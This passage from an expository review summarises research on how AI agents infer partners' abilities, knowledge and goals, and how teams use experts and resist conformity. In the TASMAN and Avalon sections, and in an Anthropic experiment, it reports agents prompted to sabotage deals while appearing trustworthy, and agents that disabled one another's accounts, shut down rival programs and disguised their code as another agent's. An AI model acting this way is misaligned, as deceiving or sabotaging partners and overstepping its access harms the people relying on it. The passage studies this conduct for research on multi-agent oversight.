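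Feng and colleagues' memory system includes a table of relationships for this purpose. After each question, the system subtracts the group's average result from each partner's result, then multiplies the two differences for each pair of partners. A pair's entry in the table rises if both partners were above average or both below, and falls if they were on opposite sides. In the tests with changing partners, adding this table improved accuracy in 18 of 20 combinations of model and stream, by up to 3.1 percentage points.

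The calculation gives the observer no warning in the most dangerous case, when every partner is wrong. Each partner's result then equals the group's average, so all the remainders are zero and the table doesn't show the shared failure. The calculation also treats a group with two right partners and one wrong one the same as a group with one right partner and two wrong ones.

Shared mistakes can also make partners' track records inaccurate. An observer without an answer key might treat the majority's answer as correct. Partners with the same misconception would then get good records, and a partner that was alone in answering correctly would get a bad one. In the sample history printed in *Epistemic Context Learning*, no two partners ever give the same answer, so the problem does not arise there.

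### Working out abilities from actions

A record can consist of actions instead of answers. Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, describe a method called CE-CM that estimates what a partner can do from how a shared task unfolded. The observer is a planning program, not a language model. It represents the partner as a list of yes/no capabilities, such as being able to pick things up in the kitchen. After each task, the program

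1. draws 500 possible lists of capabilities at random,
2. plans how a team with each list would have done the task,
3. keeps the lists whose plans resemble what actually happened, and
4. credits the partner with each capability that appears in more than half of the lists kept so far.

This lets the observer learn from what a partner avoids. If a capable partner would have fetched the plate but this one left it, ability lists that include handling plates will fit its behavior badly. But the partner may have left the plate by choice, so the method works only if the planner can predict what a capable partner would choose.

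In a simulated household with 20 capabilities, the estimates were almost entirely correct after five tasks. In a version of the cooking game Overcooked with ten capabilities, the error after five tasks was still 18–20%. Many plans work about equally well in that game, so the observer learns less about a partner's abilities from its actions. The estimates reduced how often the observer gave its partner impossible jobs, but for two of the three kinds of partner they hardly reduced how often the partner had to correct the observer. When a simulated partner's abilities changed after five tasks, the method adapted and its error fell to about 10%.

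Tisnikar and colleagues then recorded 15 people playing a total of 225 Overcooked games that restricted their abilities. Comparing each person with a single ideal plan gave errors of 46–75%, depending on the restriction. Comparing them with up to 50 varied plans reduced the errors to 27–39%.

This is a large improvement, but the result is still weak. In two of the three restricted groups, people lacked three of the ten abilities the paper lists. An observer that assumed they could do everything would have had an error of 30% for each group, and the improved method's errors were 29% and 27%.

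CE-CM also relies on information that language-model agents often lack. It is given the shared goal and a complete list of relevant capabilities, and it assumes the partner knows what both agents can do and corrects the observer when necessary. It also treats each capability as something an agent either has or lacks, which would suit language models poorly because a model may solve a kind of problem on 70% of attempts.

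### Estimating an agent from other agents' results

An observer may have no record for a partner but know how similar agents have performed. The *Scalable Delphi* experiment described earlier tested this situation with hidden results from cybersecurity benchmarks. Estimates by GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 correlated with the true success rates at 0.91 to 0.98, with average errors of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points.

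The researchers then removed information to find out what the estimates depended on. On Cybench and CyberGym, the models estimated an agent's overall success rate. With full information, the average correlations were 0.97 on Cybench and 0.92 on CyberGym. When the models saw only numbers, without the names and descriptions of the agents and benchmarks, the correlations fell to −0.22 and −0.40.

The negative values probably come from how the test works. Hiding a strong agent's result lowers the average of the rest, so an observer that guesses near that average guesses lower for strong agents than for weak ones. Naming the agents restored most of the accuracy, while describing only the benchmark made little difference.

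The models therefore relied mainly on being told who the partner was, but they were not simply remembering published scores. When *Scalable Delphi* asked them to recall the Cybench results without any other agents' results to compare, their average errors were 18.9 points for GPT-5.1 and 13.4 for Opus, compared with 4.5 and 4.9 in the main test.

The estimates were less reliable for agents whose performance fell outside the range of those shown. The largest error on CyberGym was for an agent that outperformed every agent the models had seen, as new models often do. The models gave a plausible range with each estimate, but these ranges contained the true value only 39–80% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

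Uneven skills also limited the accuracy of the estimates. The third benchmark, BountyBench, gives separate results for finding software flaws, exploiting them and repairing them. The overall correlation was at least 0.95, partly because the estimates reflected that repairing flaws was generally easier than finding them. Within a single type of task, the average correlation was 0.71.

Even an agent's underlying model can be a poor predictor of its results. OpenAI's o3 repaired 90% of the flaws when it ran in the company's Codex software, which has tools for reading and editing code. In a simpler research agent that could only run terminal commands, the same model repaired 35%.

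## Inferring what a partner knows and wants

To score an observer's estimate of what a partner knew when it acted, or what it was trying to achieve, researchers first have to establish the truth. They can't check it directly, the way they can run a program to see whether o3 has fixed a bug, and every method of establishing it has a weakness.

Researchers can set a partner's goal by writing it into its instructions, but a partner given a hostile goal is usually also told to hide it. In *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (Ellawela, 2026), language models play Avalon, a game in which a hidden "evil" team tries to make the group's missions fail. Before an evil player speaks, its prompt adds a reminder to "deceive and create confusion while appearing trustworthy". A saboteur can easily sound friendly, so its goal is harder to detect than a programmer's lack of skill, which shows when the program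 fails its tests.

A model may also infer more about its partner than it reports. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) had Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B play games with hidden strategies, cards and identities. They asked each model about the hidden facts and also trained a probe to read the same facts from the network's internal activity. The probe was more accurate than the model's answers in four of five comparisons. Its training on games with known answers doesn't fully explain this, because the same kind of predictor, trained on the game information in the prompt, stayed near chance on the harder facts, such as the opponent's type. The models had therefore made some of the inferences themselves, and their answers understated what they had inferred.

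### Following two people through a building

*LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind* (Kowalyshyn and Scheutz, 2026) used video as ground truth. In the recordings, a searcher walks through a building looking for coloured boxes while a director gives spoken instructions from an incomplete map. Six conversations, totalling 1,142 utterances, also include footage from a camera on the searcher's head.

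Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and a small Gemma model read the transcripts and, after each utterance, updated an account of what the searcher and director believed, what each thought the other believed, and what each intended to do. Two people produced an account from the dialogue alone. The researchers used another account, by people who had also seen the video, as the ground truth.

A language model then listed every mismatch between each account and the video-informed one. The table shows the total mismatches across the six conversations. "Opposing beliefs" means that an account described the two people as holding incompatible beliefs about the same thing, such as which room held the green box. An unsupported belief is one that the video-informed account neither confirmed nor contradicted.

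| Account | Opposing beliefs | Missing updates | Unsupported beliefs | False beliefs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 181 | 394 | 645 | 18 | 1,238 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 931 | 930 | 1,510 | 25 | 3,396 |
| Gemma | 813 | 1 | 446 | 5 | 1,265 |
| People without video | 958 | 383 | 233 | 3 | 1,577 |

By these totals, o3-mini and Gemma did better than the people, but each model had checked its own account, and Claude had checked the people's. When the researchers went through the first conversation by hand, they upheld 88% of the mismatches listed for o3-mini, 79% for Gemma, 73% for Claude and 52% for the people. That left 98 errors for the people in that conversation, 147 for Gemma, 155 for o3-mini and 383 for Claude. This comparison is still rough, because the researchers did not look for mismatches that the judges had missed, and a model that writes down fewer beliefs has fewer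 to get wrong.

The clearest difference is that all three models added plausible details about what someone believed or wanted when nothing in the conversation or the video supported them. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz found that the models had most trouble with spatial descriptions and with the hesitations and false starts of ordinary speech. Agents' messages to one another rarely contain hesitations or false starts, so that problem may matter less between agents. Some errors were unavoidable, because the transcript can't show that a searcher noticed a box if the searcher said nothing.

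### Forgetting what the partner cannot see

Fiction avoids the problem of missing evidence, since a writer can decide exactly what a character has seen. *Are LLMs Smarter Than Chimpanzees?* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests models on short stories that contain a fact the main character can't know. In one, Mark throws a stick for his dog in a park, and the dog stops beside a badly injured person where Mark can't see them. The model has to choose whether Mark will look for the dog or call for an ambulance. The correct answer is that he will look for the dog, because he hasn't seen the injured person.

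The researchers first released the benchmark in January 2026 and later added newer models. It has 500 such questions, with stories averaging 93 words. The score is the share of correct choices between two actions, so guessing would get 50%. Claude Opus 4.5 got 69%, Gemini 3 Pro 67%, GPT-5.4 61% and GPT-4o 49%. Two people got 92% on a sample of 50 questions. With a sample that small, the true human figure could be as low as about 81%, which would still be well above the best model. More reasoning hardly helped GPT-5, which got 57% at its lowest reasoning setting and 58% at its highest.

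An instruction to pay attention to what the characters know did help, raising accuracy by 14.8 points on average and bringing the best model to 85%. Much of the failure therefore came from not noticing that a character's knowledge mattered. The ordering agent in the supply-chain example could make the same mistake. After reading a corrected sales report, it might expect the next forecast to reflect the correction without considering whether the forecasting agent had received it.

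Yang and colleagues also tested the reverse inference, from an action to the knowledge behind it. An observer with this ability might notice a leak, for example when a negotiator seems to know the other side's lowest acceptable price. They gave the models 1,000 longer stories, half of which were flawed because a character acted on something the character could not have known. Claude Opus 4.5 classified 68% of the stories correctly, compared with 76% for people. Gemini 3 Pro caught 86% of the flawed stories but accepted only 28% of the sound ones. GPT-4o caught only 10% of the flawed stories and accepted 92% of the sound ones.

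In all these stories the observer knows more than the character. Agents that work together usually each know something the other doesn't, so an observer must also allow for facts it hasn't seen.

### Reading the reason for a hint

In the cooperative card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own and must play cards in the right order. A hint can reveal only a colour or a number, so the player who receives it must work out why the partner gave it. In *LLM-HANABI*, Liang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models, each in 30 to 50 five-player games. For each hint, the giver recorded its reason and predicted how the recipient would understand it, and the recipient recorded its own interpretation. After the game, another language model scored how closely these statements matched.

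Average scores for how well recipients' interpretations matched the stated reasons ranged from 62 out of 100 for Llama 3.1 8B to 87 for DeepSeek-R1. Every model scored lower at predicting the recipient's interpretation, with scores from 21 to 72.

Models that interpreted their partner's hints well tended to score well in the game (a correlation of 0.76). The correlation was weaker, at 0.58, for predicting how the partner would interpret their own hints. Liang and colleagues conclude that understanding a partner's reasons matters more for cooperation than predicting how the partner will understand one's own. But with only 14 models, the margins of error run from about 0.38 to 0.92 for the first correlation and 0.07 to 0.85 for the second, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Good interpretation was also not enough for good play, since even the best average game score, by DeepSeek-R1,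 was only 30 out of 100.

This experiment uses the reason the hinting agent wrote down as the correct answer. A model's stated reason may not be what led it to choose the hint, and a vague reason is easy to match. Still, Hanabi is a cooperative game, so players have no motive to lie about their reasons.

### Working out what a partner is doing now

An observer can also infer a partner's current goal from its movements, without conversation. Goel, Ellendula and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination*, using a simulated kitchen where the partner may switch jobs, such as from chopping to washing up. They call these jobs "skills", but the observer estimates which job the partner is doing, not how well the partner does it.

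A small program makes the estimate, and a language model uses it to choose the observer's own next job. Like the older methods that assign a partner to a type, the program updates the probability of each job by Bayes' rule. Suppose the program gives a 90% chance that the partner is chopping and a 10% chance that it is washing up. The partner then steps towards the sink, a move with a 5% chance if it is chopping and a 60% chance if it is washing up. The new probability of washing up is

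(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 57%

The program also checks for surprises. If the partner's moves were very unlikely under the previous estimate, and that estimate had been steady and confident, the program interrupts the observer and prompts the language model for a new plan. It has to run this check before updating the probabilities, because the update would make washing up the leading explanation, and a step towards the sink would then look normal.

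With GPT-4o as the planner, the program identified the partner's job correctly 79% of the time in an open kitchen, 71% in a ring-shaped one, and 61% in one where neither cook could finish a dish alone. ProAgent, an earlier language-model agent, was almost equally accurate, at 78%, 71% and 60%. However, ProAgent more often chose or continued an unsuitable job after identifying the partner's job correctly. It did so in 41% of such decisions in the open kitchen, compared with 20% for the program. The figures were 38% and 28% in the ring-shaped kitchen, and 47% and 42% in the third.

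Goel and colleagues describe this as a gap between literal theory of mind (predicting a partner) and functional theory of mind (adapting to it). Frequent replanning was not the explanation. With one group of partners in the open kitchen, the new agent interrupted itself about twice a game, while three simpler replanning rules led to 43 to 169 interruptions a game and similar scores.

The method relies on a list of jobs that the researchers wrote in advance, and it assumes that the partner would do each job much as the observer would. It could therefore be wrong about a partner with an unlisted goal or unusual habits. None of the partners tried to hide what they were doing.

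### A saboteur at the negotiating table

Sarker and colleagues designed their negotiations, called TASMAN, around a partner that hides its goal. Five organisations, including a delivery company, a city transport department and an aviation safety board, bargain over a public project. A deal settles five issues with four options each, so there are 1,024 possible deals. Each party privately assigns points to the options, up to a total of 100, and would rather have no deal than one that scores below its minimum. In the main setting, the honest parties' minimums are between 60 and 70.

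The parties take turns proposing deals for up to 15 rounds. The others vote simultaneously and give public reasons. A deal passes if four of the five parties accept it, so no single party can block it. Every game has at least seven deals that would satisfy all four honest parties.

One party, the aviation safety board, is the saboteur. Its public priorities are believable, but its secret minimum is above 100, so no deal can satisfy it. According to its instructions, a party that blocks constantly will lose influence. The instructions add that the board's vote matters only when it is decisive, so the board can seem cooperative by voting with the majority the rest of the time.

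In the main setting, two of the honest parties are pragmatic and two are hard bargainers. A second setting has three pragmatic parties and one hard bargainer. Hard bargainers may reject an acceptable deal in the hope of a better one, so an observer can't treat every rejection as sabotage.

The same five parties play 20 games, with different private scores each time. The agents don't see transcripts of earlier games and carry forward only a trust score for each partner, which starts at 0.5. The researchers ran each series ten times, usually with all five parties using the same model.

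### Three ways of forming trust

After each game, an agent reads the public transcript and updates its trust scores. Sarker and colleagues compared three methods, each leaving more of the judgement to the model than the one before.

In the first, the agent only counts events. For example, it records a positive event when a party accepts an offer that meets its stated conditions, and a negative event when a party raises a new, unexplained objection after the others have dealt with its first. A program turns the counts into a score with the Beta update that TRAVOS uses. Each game adds at most one unit of evidence, however many events the agent reports, and evidence loses a tenth of its weight after every game. One entirely positive game raises a new partner's score from 0.5 to 0.67.

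The second method gives the agent a rubric with five measures:

- how often the party's rejection helped sink a deal that failed by a single vote
- how much support the party's own proposals received
- how often it rejected a deal when at most one other voter did
- how often its own proposals failed by a single vote
- how often its votes contradicted its stated reasons and priorities

The agent chooses how much weight to give each measure and combines them into a rating for the game. In the third method, called free-form, the agent picks its own criteria and gives the rating directly. Both methods then update the score in the same way:

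new score = 0.7 × old score + 0.3 × rating for this game

A partner that starts at 0.5 and gets a rating of 0.2 in every game falls to 0.25 after five games.

Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast detected the saboteur in 82.5–100% of assessments by the fifth game of the main setting, whichever method they used. But over all 20 games, the best method depended on the model. Gemini detected the saboteur about 98% of the time with its own criteria and 74–77% with the rubric. Grok did so 75–89% of the time with its own criteria and 96–97% with the rubric. Both models detected the saboteur 90–95% of the time by counting events, which makes that method the safest choice for an untested model.

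Among the other models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.4-Mini detected the saboteur at least 92% of the time with every method when hidden reasoning was on. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4-Mini detected it 88–91% of the time by counting events, but the other two methods did badly, at 48–67%.

Detection also depended on which model played the saboteur. In addition to the single-model games, the researchers ran mixed games, in which the saboteur used one of the two main models and the honest parties used the other. Across both kinds of game, agents with free-form scores and instructions for using them detected a Gemini saboteur 97–99% of the time and a Grok saboteur 89–96% of the time. Grok agents using free-form scores detected the saboteur 14 percentage points more often when they started out suspicious, giving every partner an initial score of 0.1 instead of 0.9, but they did not clearly reach more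 deals.

Every game contained exactly one saboteur, and an observer counted as detecting it if they gave it the lowest score. In a group of four honest partners, one would probably still get the lowest score, so the experiment doesn't show how often agents would suspect a saboteur where none existed. A low score also doesn't prove that the observer had worked out the secret goal, because the observer might only have found that party hard to deal with.

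### Votes as evidence

The saboteur could say whatever suited its cover story, but voting for a good deal risked letting it pass. Votes are therefore harder to fake than words. All three methods used both. Four of the five measures in the rubric come from votes alone, and the fifth compares votes with words. Many of the events in the first method also involve comparing the two, such as when a party rejects a deal it had just endorsed.

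In the free-form method, Gemini's and Grok's descriptions of their own criteria gave a combined 73–77% of the weight to a party's consistency with its stated priorities and its willingness to compromise, and at most 3.3% to obstruction. The researchers did not test whether these criteria determined the scores.

Votes can mislead an observer who doesn't know why a party cast them. Using the rubric, Gemini scored an honest party below the saboteur in about one in ten comparisons. When it received a proposal from a partner it distrusted, that partner was usually an honest hard bargainer and was the saboteur only 27–30% of the time.

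Observers with different roles also interpreted the same behaviour differently. In one free-form condition, Grok's pragmatic agents gave the saboteur an average score of 0.31, while its hard bargainers gave it 0.56. Hard bargainers often took steady rejection as a sign of a predictable, reliable partner, while pragmatic agents took it as unwillingness to cooperate. Each organisation kept the same role throughout, so the organisations' identities may have contributed to the difference.

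### The trust-agreement gap

Agents that could identify the saboteur did not automatically reach more deals. When they received their trust scores without instructions for using them, neither Gemini nor Grok reached agreement significantly more often than agents with no scores. Sarker and colleagues call the lost potential the trust-agreement gap:

gap = highest agreement rate the model could reach with its scores − rate it actually reaches

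Nobody can try every possible instruction to find the highest agreement rate, but any instruction that raises agreement shows that the gap is at least as large as the increase. The researchers gave the scores that Grok had formed without guidance to Grok agents that had guidance on using trust in proposals and votes. The table shows how often the games ended in a deal.

| Setting | Method | Scores alone | Same scores with guidance | Gain in points |
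|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hard bargainer | Counting events | 35.5% | 66.0% | 30.5 |
| One hard bargainer | Rubric | 37.0% | 65.0% | 28.0 |
| One hard bargainer | Free-form | 45.0% | 61.5% | 16.5 |
| Two hard bargainers | Counting events | 45.5% | 49.0% | 3.5 |
| Two hard bargainers | Rubric | 41.0% | 49.0% | 8.0 |
| Two hard bargainers | Free-form | 46.5% | 50.0% | 3.5 |

Only the gains with one hard bargainer are statistically significant, and they are larger than the improvement over having no scores. In that setting, Grok agents without scores reached a deal in 45.5% of games, more often than agents that counted events and had no guidance. Compared with that 45.5%, scores and guidance together raised the deal rate by 16 to 20.5 percentage points.

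Some of the remaining gain may come from the guidance itself. With guidance, Grok reached a deal in 49.0% of these games when everyone's score was fixed at 0.5, and in 55.5% when the scores were random. Using the real scores raised the deal rate by 12.5 to 17 percentage points over the fixed scores, a significant difference, but by only 6 to 10.5 points over the random ones.

The voting rule explains why agents needed help. In most failed games, an honest party proposed a deal that would have satisfied every honest party, but one hard bargainer and the saboteur both rejected it. The hard bargainer usually gave the saboteur its lowest score, but it reasoned in only 0.8% of these cases that the saboteur would vote no and that its own rejection would therefore defeat the deal. With guidance, Grok's hard bargainers accepted more offers from honest parties, and when they did, they more often argued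 that the saboteur would keep blocking.

The same guidance revealed no gap for Gemini. Its agreement rate changed by −3.5 to +4.0 points, although it had formed the most accurate scores. The researchers did not replay old scores for Gemini, so its agents formed new ones under guidance. When a Gemini agent cast the deciding rejection, it had ignored its trust scores or set them aside 74–94% of the time, compared with 10–16% for Grok, so a different instruction might reveal a gap. With reasoning switched on, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.4-Mini agreed in about 95% of games without any scores, which left little to improve.

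### Liars, majorities and rivals

Anthropic tested how its Claude models handle unreliable partners and misleading majorities. In one experiment from its *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026), a listener makes 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, about a world it can't see. Four scripted scouts send it partly overlapping reports. One scout lies at a fixed rate about facts that matter to the decision, and nobody warns the listener that a source might be unreliable. A false report eventually contradicts an honest one, so a careful listener can identify the liar.

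As the scout lied more often, the Sonnet models' accuracy at choosing routes fell to 0.62, while Claude Mythos 5 stayed near 0.85. Newer models generally came closer to matching a listener that knows whom to believe. However, the models did not need to infer the scout's intent, because a scout with a faulty speedometer could have produced similar contradictions.

The second experiment tested whether a group would listen to one member with decisive information. Four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, but individual agents also had facts that together showed the other was better. In 400 trials per model, a majority chose the right option about 85% of the time in groups of Mythos 5 agents, but only 17–36% of the time with the other models, which is below the 50% expected by chance. A single agent with all the facts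 was right nearly 100% of the time.

This failure can happen because an agent does not mention what it alone knows, or because the others give that information too little weight. Only the second is a misjudgement of a partner, and the group's score does not show which one occurred.

In the first experiment, a listener also does better by discounting the scout that disagrees with the rest, whereas in the second, a group does better by believing the member that disagrees. Anthropic points out that making agents more sceptical in general would therefore fix one problem and worsen the other. An observer needs evidence about the particular partner and what that partner could know.

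In a third experiment, agents wrongly inferred hostility. Three copies of one model each had to convert the same program to a different language, and at first none knew about the others. When their work began to disappear because their instructions conflicted, agents of every model quickly assumed that someone was obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down rival programs, and disguised their own code as another agent's.

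Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98% of their 120 runs, though in some of these one agent had first locked the others out. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled. Agents that made peace often left messages in the shared files to explain their goals and apologise. These messages gave the agents information they could not get from behaviour alone, because an agent that overwrites a colleague's work on its owner's orders looks much like one that does so out of malice.

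## Acting on an estimate: deferring, checking and adapting

In Sarker and colleagues' negotiations, agents often identified the saboteur but still failed to reach a deal (the trust-agreement gap). Similarly, a team of agents may know which member is best at a task and still give a worse answer than that member would have given alone.

Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, measured how much performance teams lose like this. They compared teams that knew which member was the expert ("told" teams) with teams that did not, and split the loss in two:

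identification gap = told team's performance − untold team's performance

leveraging gap = expert's performance alone − told team's performance

Better inference about partners can close only the identification gap. The paper's central finding is that the leveraging gap is the main problem. If so, making agents better at judging one another's abilities would help their teams only a little.

### Three ranking exercises

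The first experiments used exercises from research on human groups. In NASA Moon Survival, the team ranks 15 items by how useful they would be after a crash landing on the Moon. Lost at Sea is the same exercise set after a yacht fire. In Student Body President, the team ranks four candidates. The facts that everyone sees suggest the wrong ranking, and the team needs additional, hidden facts to find the right one. The score is the total distance between the team's positions and the correct ones, so an item that belongs first but is ranked third adds 2 to the error.

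Each team had four agents, all running on Claude 3.5 Haiku, all on GPT-4o-mini, or two on each. The researchers made one agent the expert by giving it the official reasoning about every item, or all the hidden facts about the candidates. The agents first formed their own opinions, then shared them and held four rounds of discussion in random speaking order. Each then gave a final answer, and a majority vote decided the team's answer. The expert had one vote, so its answer could win only if other agents deferred to it.

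The "told" teams had firm instructions to adopt the expert's whole ranking, change an item only for a clear reason, and avoid averaging. The table shows average error, where lower is better. The ranges for the expert come from separate runs.

| Exercise | Untold team | Told team | Expert alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA Moon Survival | 25.1 | 25.4 | 14.8–15.0 |
| Lost at Sea | 31.8 | 30.6 | 20.0–21.4 |
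| Student Body President | 6.1 | 4.6 | 2.5–2.6 |

On the two survival exercises, naming the expert hardly changed the team's error, and teams still did far worse than the expert. On Student Body President, naming the expert reduced the error by about 1.6 points but left teams about 2.0 points worse than the expert. In another version, the researchers divided the hidden facts among all four agents. These teams had a higher error than a single agent with all the facts, and telling them who knew what removed about half of the difference.

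Discussion by itself did not harm the answers. When all four agents had the expert's information, the team did about as well as one expert alone. The team did worse than the expert only when some agents knew more than others.

### Averaging away the expert's view

In one transcript from the Moon exercise, a non-expert suggested moving the portable heating unit up to 7th place. The expert refused because the crew would be on the sunlit side and their spacesuits already controlled temperature. Another non-expert praised the expert's points and proposed 8th place as a compromise.

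Pappu and colleagues had Gemini 3.0 Pro label such moves in 30 conversations per exercise, all from teams that had been told who their expert was. Teams whose non-experts compromised more often fell further behind the expert, with correlations of 0.55 on the Moon exercise and 0.69 on Student Body President. Teams also did worse when the expert made concessions and better when non-experts deferred. The Lost at Sea results showed the same pattern but were not significant. These correlations do not prove that compromise caused the losses, because a team that starts further from the expert's ranking also has more to compromise about.

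Simple arithmetic shows how averaging could do the damage. Suppose the expert correctly ranks an item 13th and everyone else ranks it 5th. The average is 9th in a team of two, 7th in a team of four and 6th in a team of eight. In general, if the others are D places away from the expert and the team has n members, the average misses the right position by

D × (n − 1) / n

The researchers tested teams of those three sizes, and larger teams did fall further behind their expert in every exercise. The correlations between team size and the shortfall ranged from 0.32 to 0.59.

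Averaging also limits the harm that one bad member can do. In a separate test where no agent had expert information, the researchers gave one agent the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the team. The teams' rankings got only slightly worse. In a team of four, a saboteur that places an item eight positions too low moves the average by two. But the test had only three runs per condition and did not measure whether the other agents recognised the saboteur. They may have given little weight to any member that disagreed with the rest, including an expert.

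The agents could defer when their instructions were strict enough. On the Moon exercise, an automatic search for better instructions cut the error of teams that were told who the expert was from 23.2 to 16.8, compared with 13.6 for the expert alone. The best instructions presented exact copying of the expert as the safest strategy. Pappu and colleagues conclude that deliberation is the bottleneck, since the teams did best when they had little left to deliberate about. But the new wording removed two-thirds of the leveraging gap, so much of the gap reflects how these models interpret an instruction to defer.

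The paper contrasts its results with those of human teams, which it describes as reliably performing as well as their expert once they know who the expert is. That description is based on psychology studies published between 1982 and 2002. Pappu and colleagues did not test human teams themselves, so the people in those studies may have had clearer instructions than the agents, or experts whose advantage was easier to see.

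### Naming the expert on exam questions

The paper's headline result is weaker on its other tests, which used 100 questions from each of five benchmarks: MMLU-Pro, GPQA, SimpleQA (short factual questions), MATH-500 (competition mathematics) and the text-only part of Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions). Each team consisted of four different models. The GPQA team, for example, had o4-mini, Claude Opus 4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o. The upper bound in the table is the score a team would get if it chose a correct answer whenever at least one member had given one.

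| Benchmark | Best single model | Untold team | Told team | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 86.5% | 86% | 86% | 91.8% |
| GPQA | 78% | 76% | 83% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA | 52% | 51% | 60% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 29% | 28% | 36% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 | 73.5% | 63% | 75% | 79% |

Telling teams who the expert was gained them 7, 9 and 12 points on GPQA, SimpleQA and MATH-500, leaving gaps of 5.8, 2.3 and 4 points. Identifying the expert was therefore the larger problem on these three benchmarks. Leveraging the expert's ability was the larger problem on Humanity's Last Exam and the only one on MMLU-Pro. Teams given the expert's identity also beat their best single model on every benchmark except MMLU-Pro.

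Teams that are told who the expert is fall 3.7% to 24.2% short of the upper bound. The paper reports this range as 6.3% to 41.1%, but those figures come from the same calculation for teams that are not told.

Each benchmark has only 100 questions, so a score of 83% is compatible with a true rate from about 74% to 89%. Across all five benchmarks, teams that were told answered 340 questions correctly, compared with 304 for teams that weren't. If the two sets of results are independent, chance would produce a difference that large only about 2% of the time.

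The size of the gain also depended on how the agents communicated. In a debate format, where agents answered separately and then revised after reading one another's answers, naming the expert raised the team's score by only 9 questions out of 500, leaving it 49 below the upper bound. When agents could stay silent in any round, the score rose by 15, leaving it 40 below. The headline claim fits the benchmark results better under these formats.

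Naming the expert also gave these teams information that no observer would normally have. The researchers chose the expert separately for each question, after marking the members' answers, and picked a member that was right whenever there was one. The name therefore pointed to the correct answer, and on SimpleQA the instructions even described the expert's answer as known to be correct. An observer that knew only which model was best overall could copy that model's answers, but would then do no better than the scores in the "best single model" column.

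The upper bound is also generous, because it counts lucky guesses as expertise. If four agents guess independently on a question with four options, at least one will be right 68% of the time. Some apparent failures to use expertise may therefore be failures to pick out a lucky guess.

Results for rankings and exam answers may differ because agents can compromise on a rank, such as 8th place for a heating unit, but can't pick an answer halfway between options B and C. The models differed too, since the exam teams included much stronger ones, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

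### Following a majority

Often an observer does not know who the expert is and only sees that several partners disagree with it. If it gives up its own answer for the one they share, researchers call this conformity. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) tested conformity in 23 open models with 14 to 70 billion parameters. Each model answered a question alone, then answered again after reading that four other models all gave a different answer. The researchers wrote the peers' answers themselves.

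| Questions | Right answers given up for the group's wrong one | Wrong answers corrected by a group that was right |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 22.8% | 59.6% |
| GPQA | 54.8% | 70.0% |
| SimpleQA | 71.0% | 94.3% |

Giving up a right answer can be reasonable. These models got 36.9% of GPQA questions right on average. Suppose a model with that accuracy has four independent, equally accurate peers, and everyone's errors are spread evenly over the three wrong options. If all four peers agree on another answer, then by Bayes' rule their answer has a 72% chance of being right and the model's own has a 13% chance, so the model should switch. It does badly in the experiment only because the researchers deliberately made the peers wrong.

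The models conformed less when they were better able to check an answer. Across the 57 MMLU subjects, their conformity fell as their accuracy rose, with a correlation of −0.92. Peers that expressed great certainty were less persuasive than peers that simply stated an answer (18.6% against 22.8% on MMLU), while peers that added a one-line reason were slightly more persuasive.

Instructions to resist pressure mostly made the models more stubborn. The strongest earlier method, which asks a model to reflect, saved 7.9 points of right answers on MMLU but lost 15.3 points of useful corrections. Hussain and Nielbo's own prompt, which asked for a decision on the merits, had the same problem. Reasoning through the question first, which gave the model evidence that did not come from its peers, was the only method that improved both measures. It did so only in the 20 MMLU subjects where a model can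 work out the answer, such as mathematics, where it saved 7.2 points of right answers and added 9.6 points of corrections.

Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion with four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and six scripted peers. Compared with a group of mixed opinion, peers that were all wrong raised the share of right answers lost from 15.6% to 62.9%, while peers that were all right raised the share of wrong answers corrected only from 32.7% to 51.5%. But the mixed group already favoured the right answer, because three of its six members gave it and the others each gave a different wrong one. Without that baseline, the comparison is between 62.9% of right answers lost and 51.5% of wrong answers corrected. In Hussain and Nielbo's larger models, right peers had more effect than wrong ones.

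### Labels that carry no information about ability

Observers should give more weight to peers with better records, but *Epistemic Context Learning* found that small models tended to follow current answers instead. Similarly, *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025) found that a larger majority increased conformity more than a longer history of earlier discussions.

Models respond to group labels even when the labels are unrelated to competence. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) told 12 open models that they belonged to Group Blue and showed them seven peers that all gave the same wrong answer. The models adopted that answer 16.4% of the time when the peers were also in Group Blue, 4.2% when the peers were in Group Green, and 13.3% when there were no groups. Asking the models to reason step by step removed most of the effect, though a small difference between the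 colours remained.

Adding a peer that gave the right answer sometimes made models more likely to follow a wrong majority. Soffer and colleagues averaged results over groups defined by colour, by being human or AI, and by model family. Models followed a wrong majority from their own group 16.7% of the time, and this rose to 21.4% when an outsider then gave the right answer. A competent partner from another developer might therefore fail to correct a group of similar models, or even strengthen their mistake.

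Qu and colleagues' models followed peers with job titles such as "team leader" whether those peers were right or wrong, even though a title could be evidence of ability. In the mixed group, one title raised the share of right answers lost from 15.6% to 20.6%.

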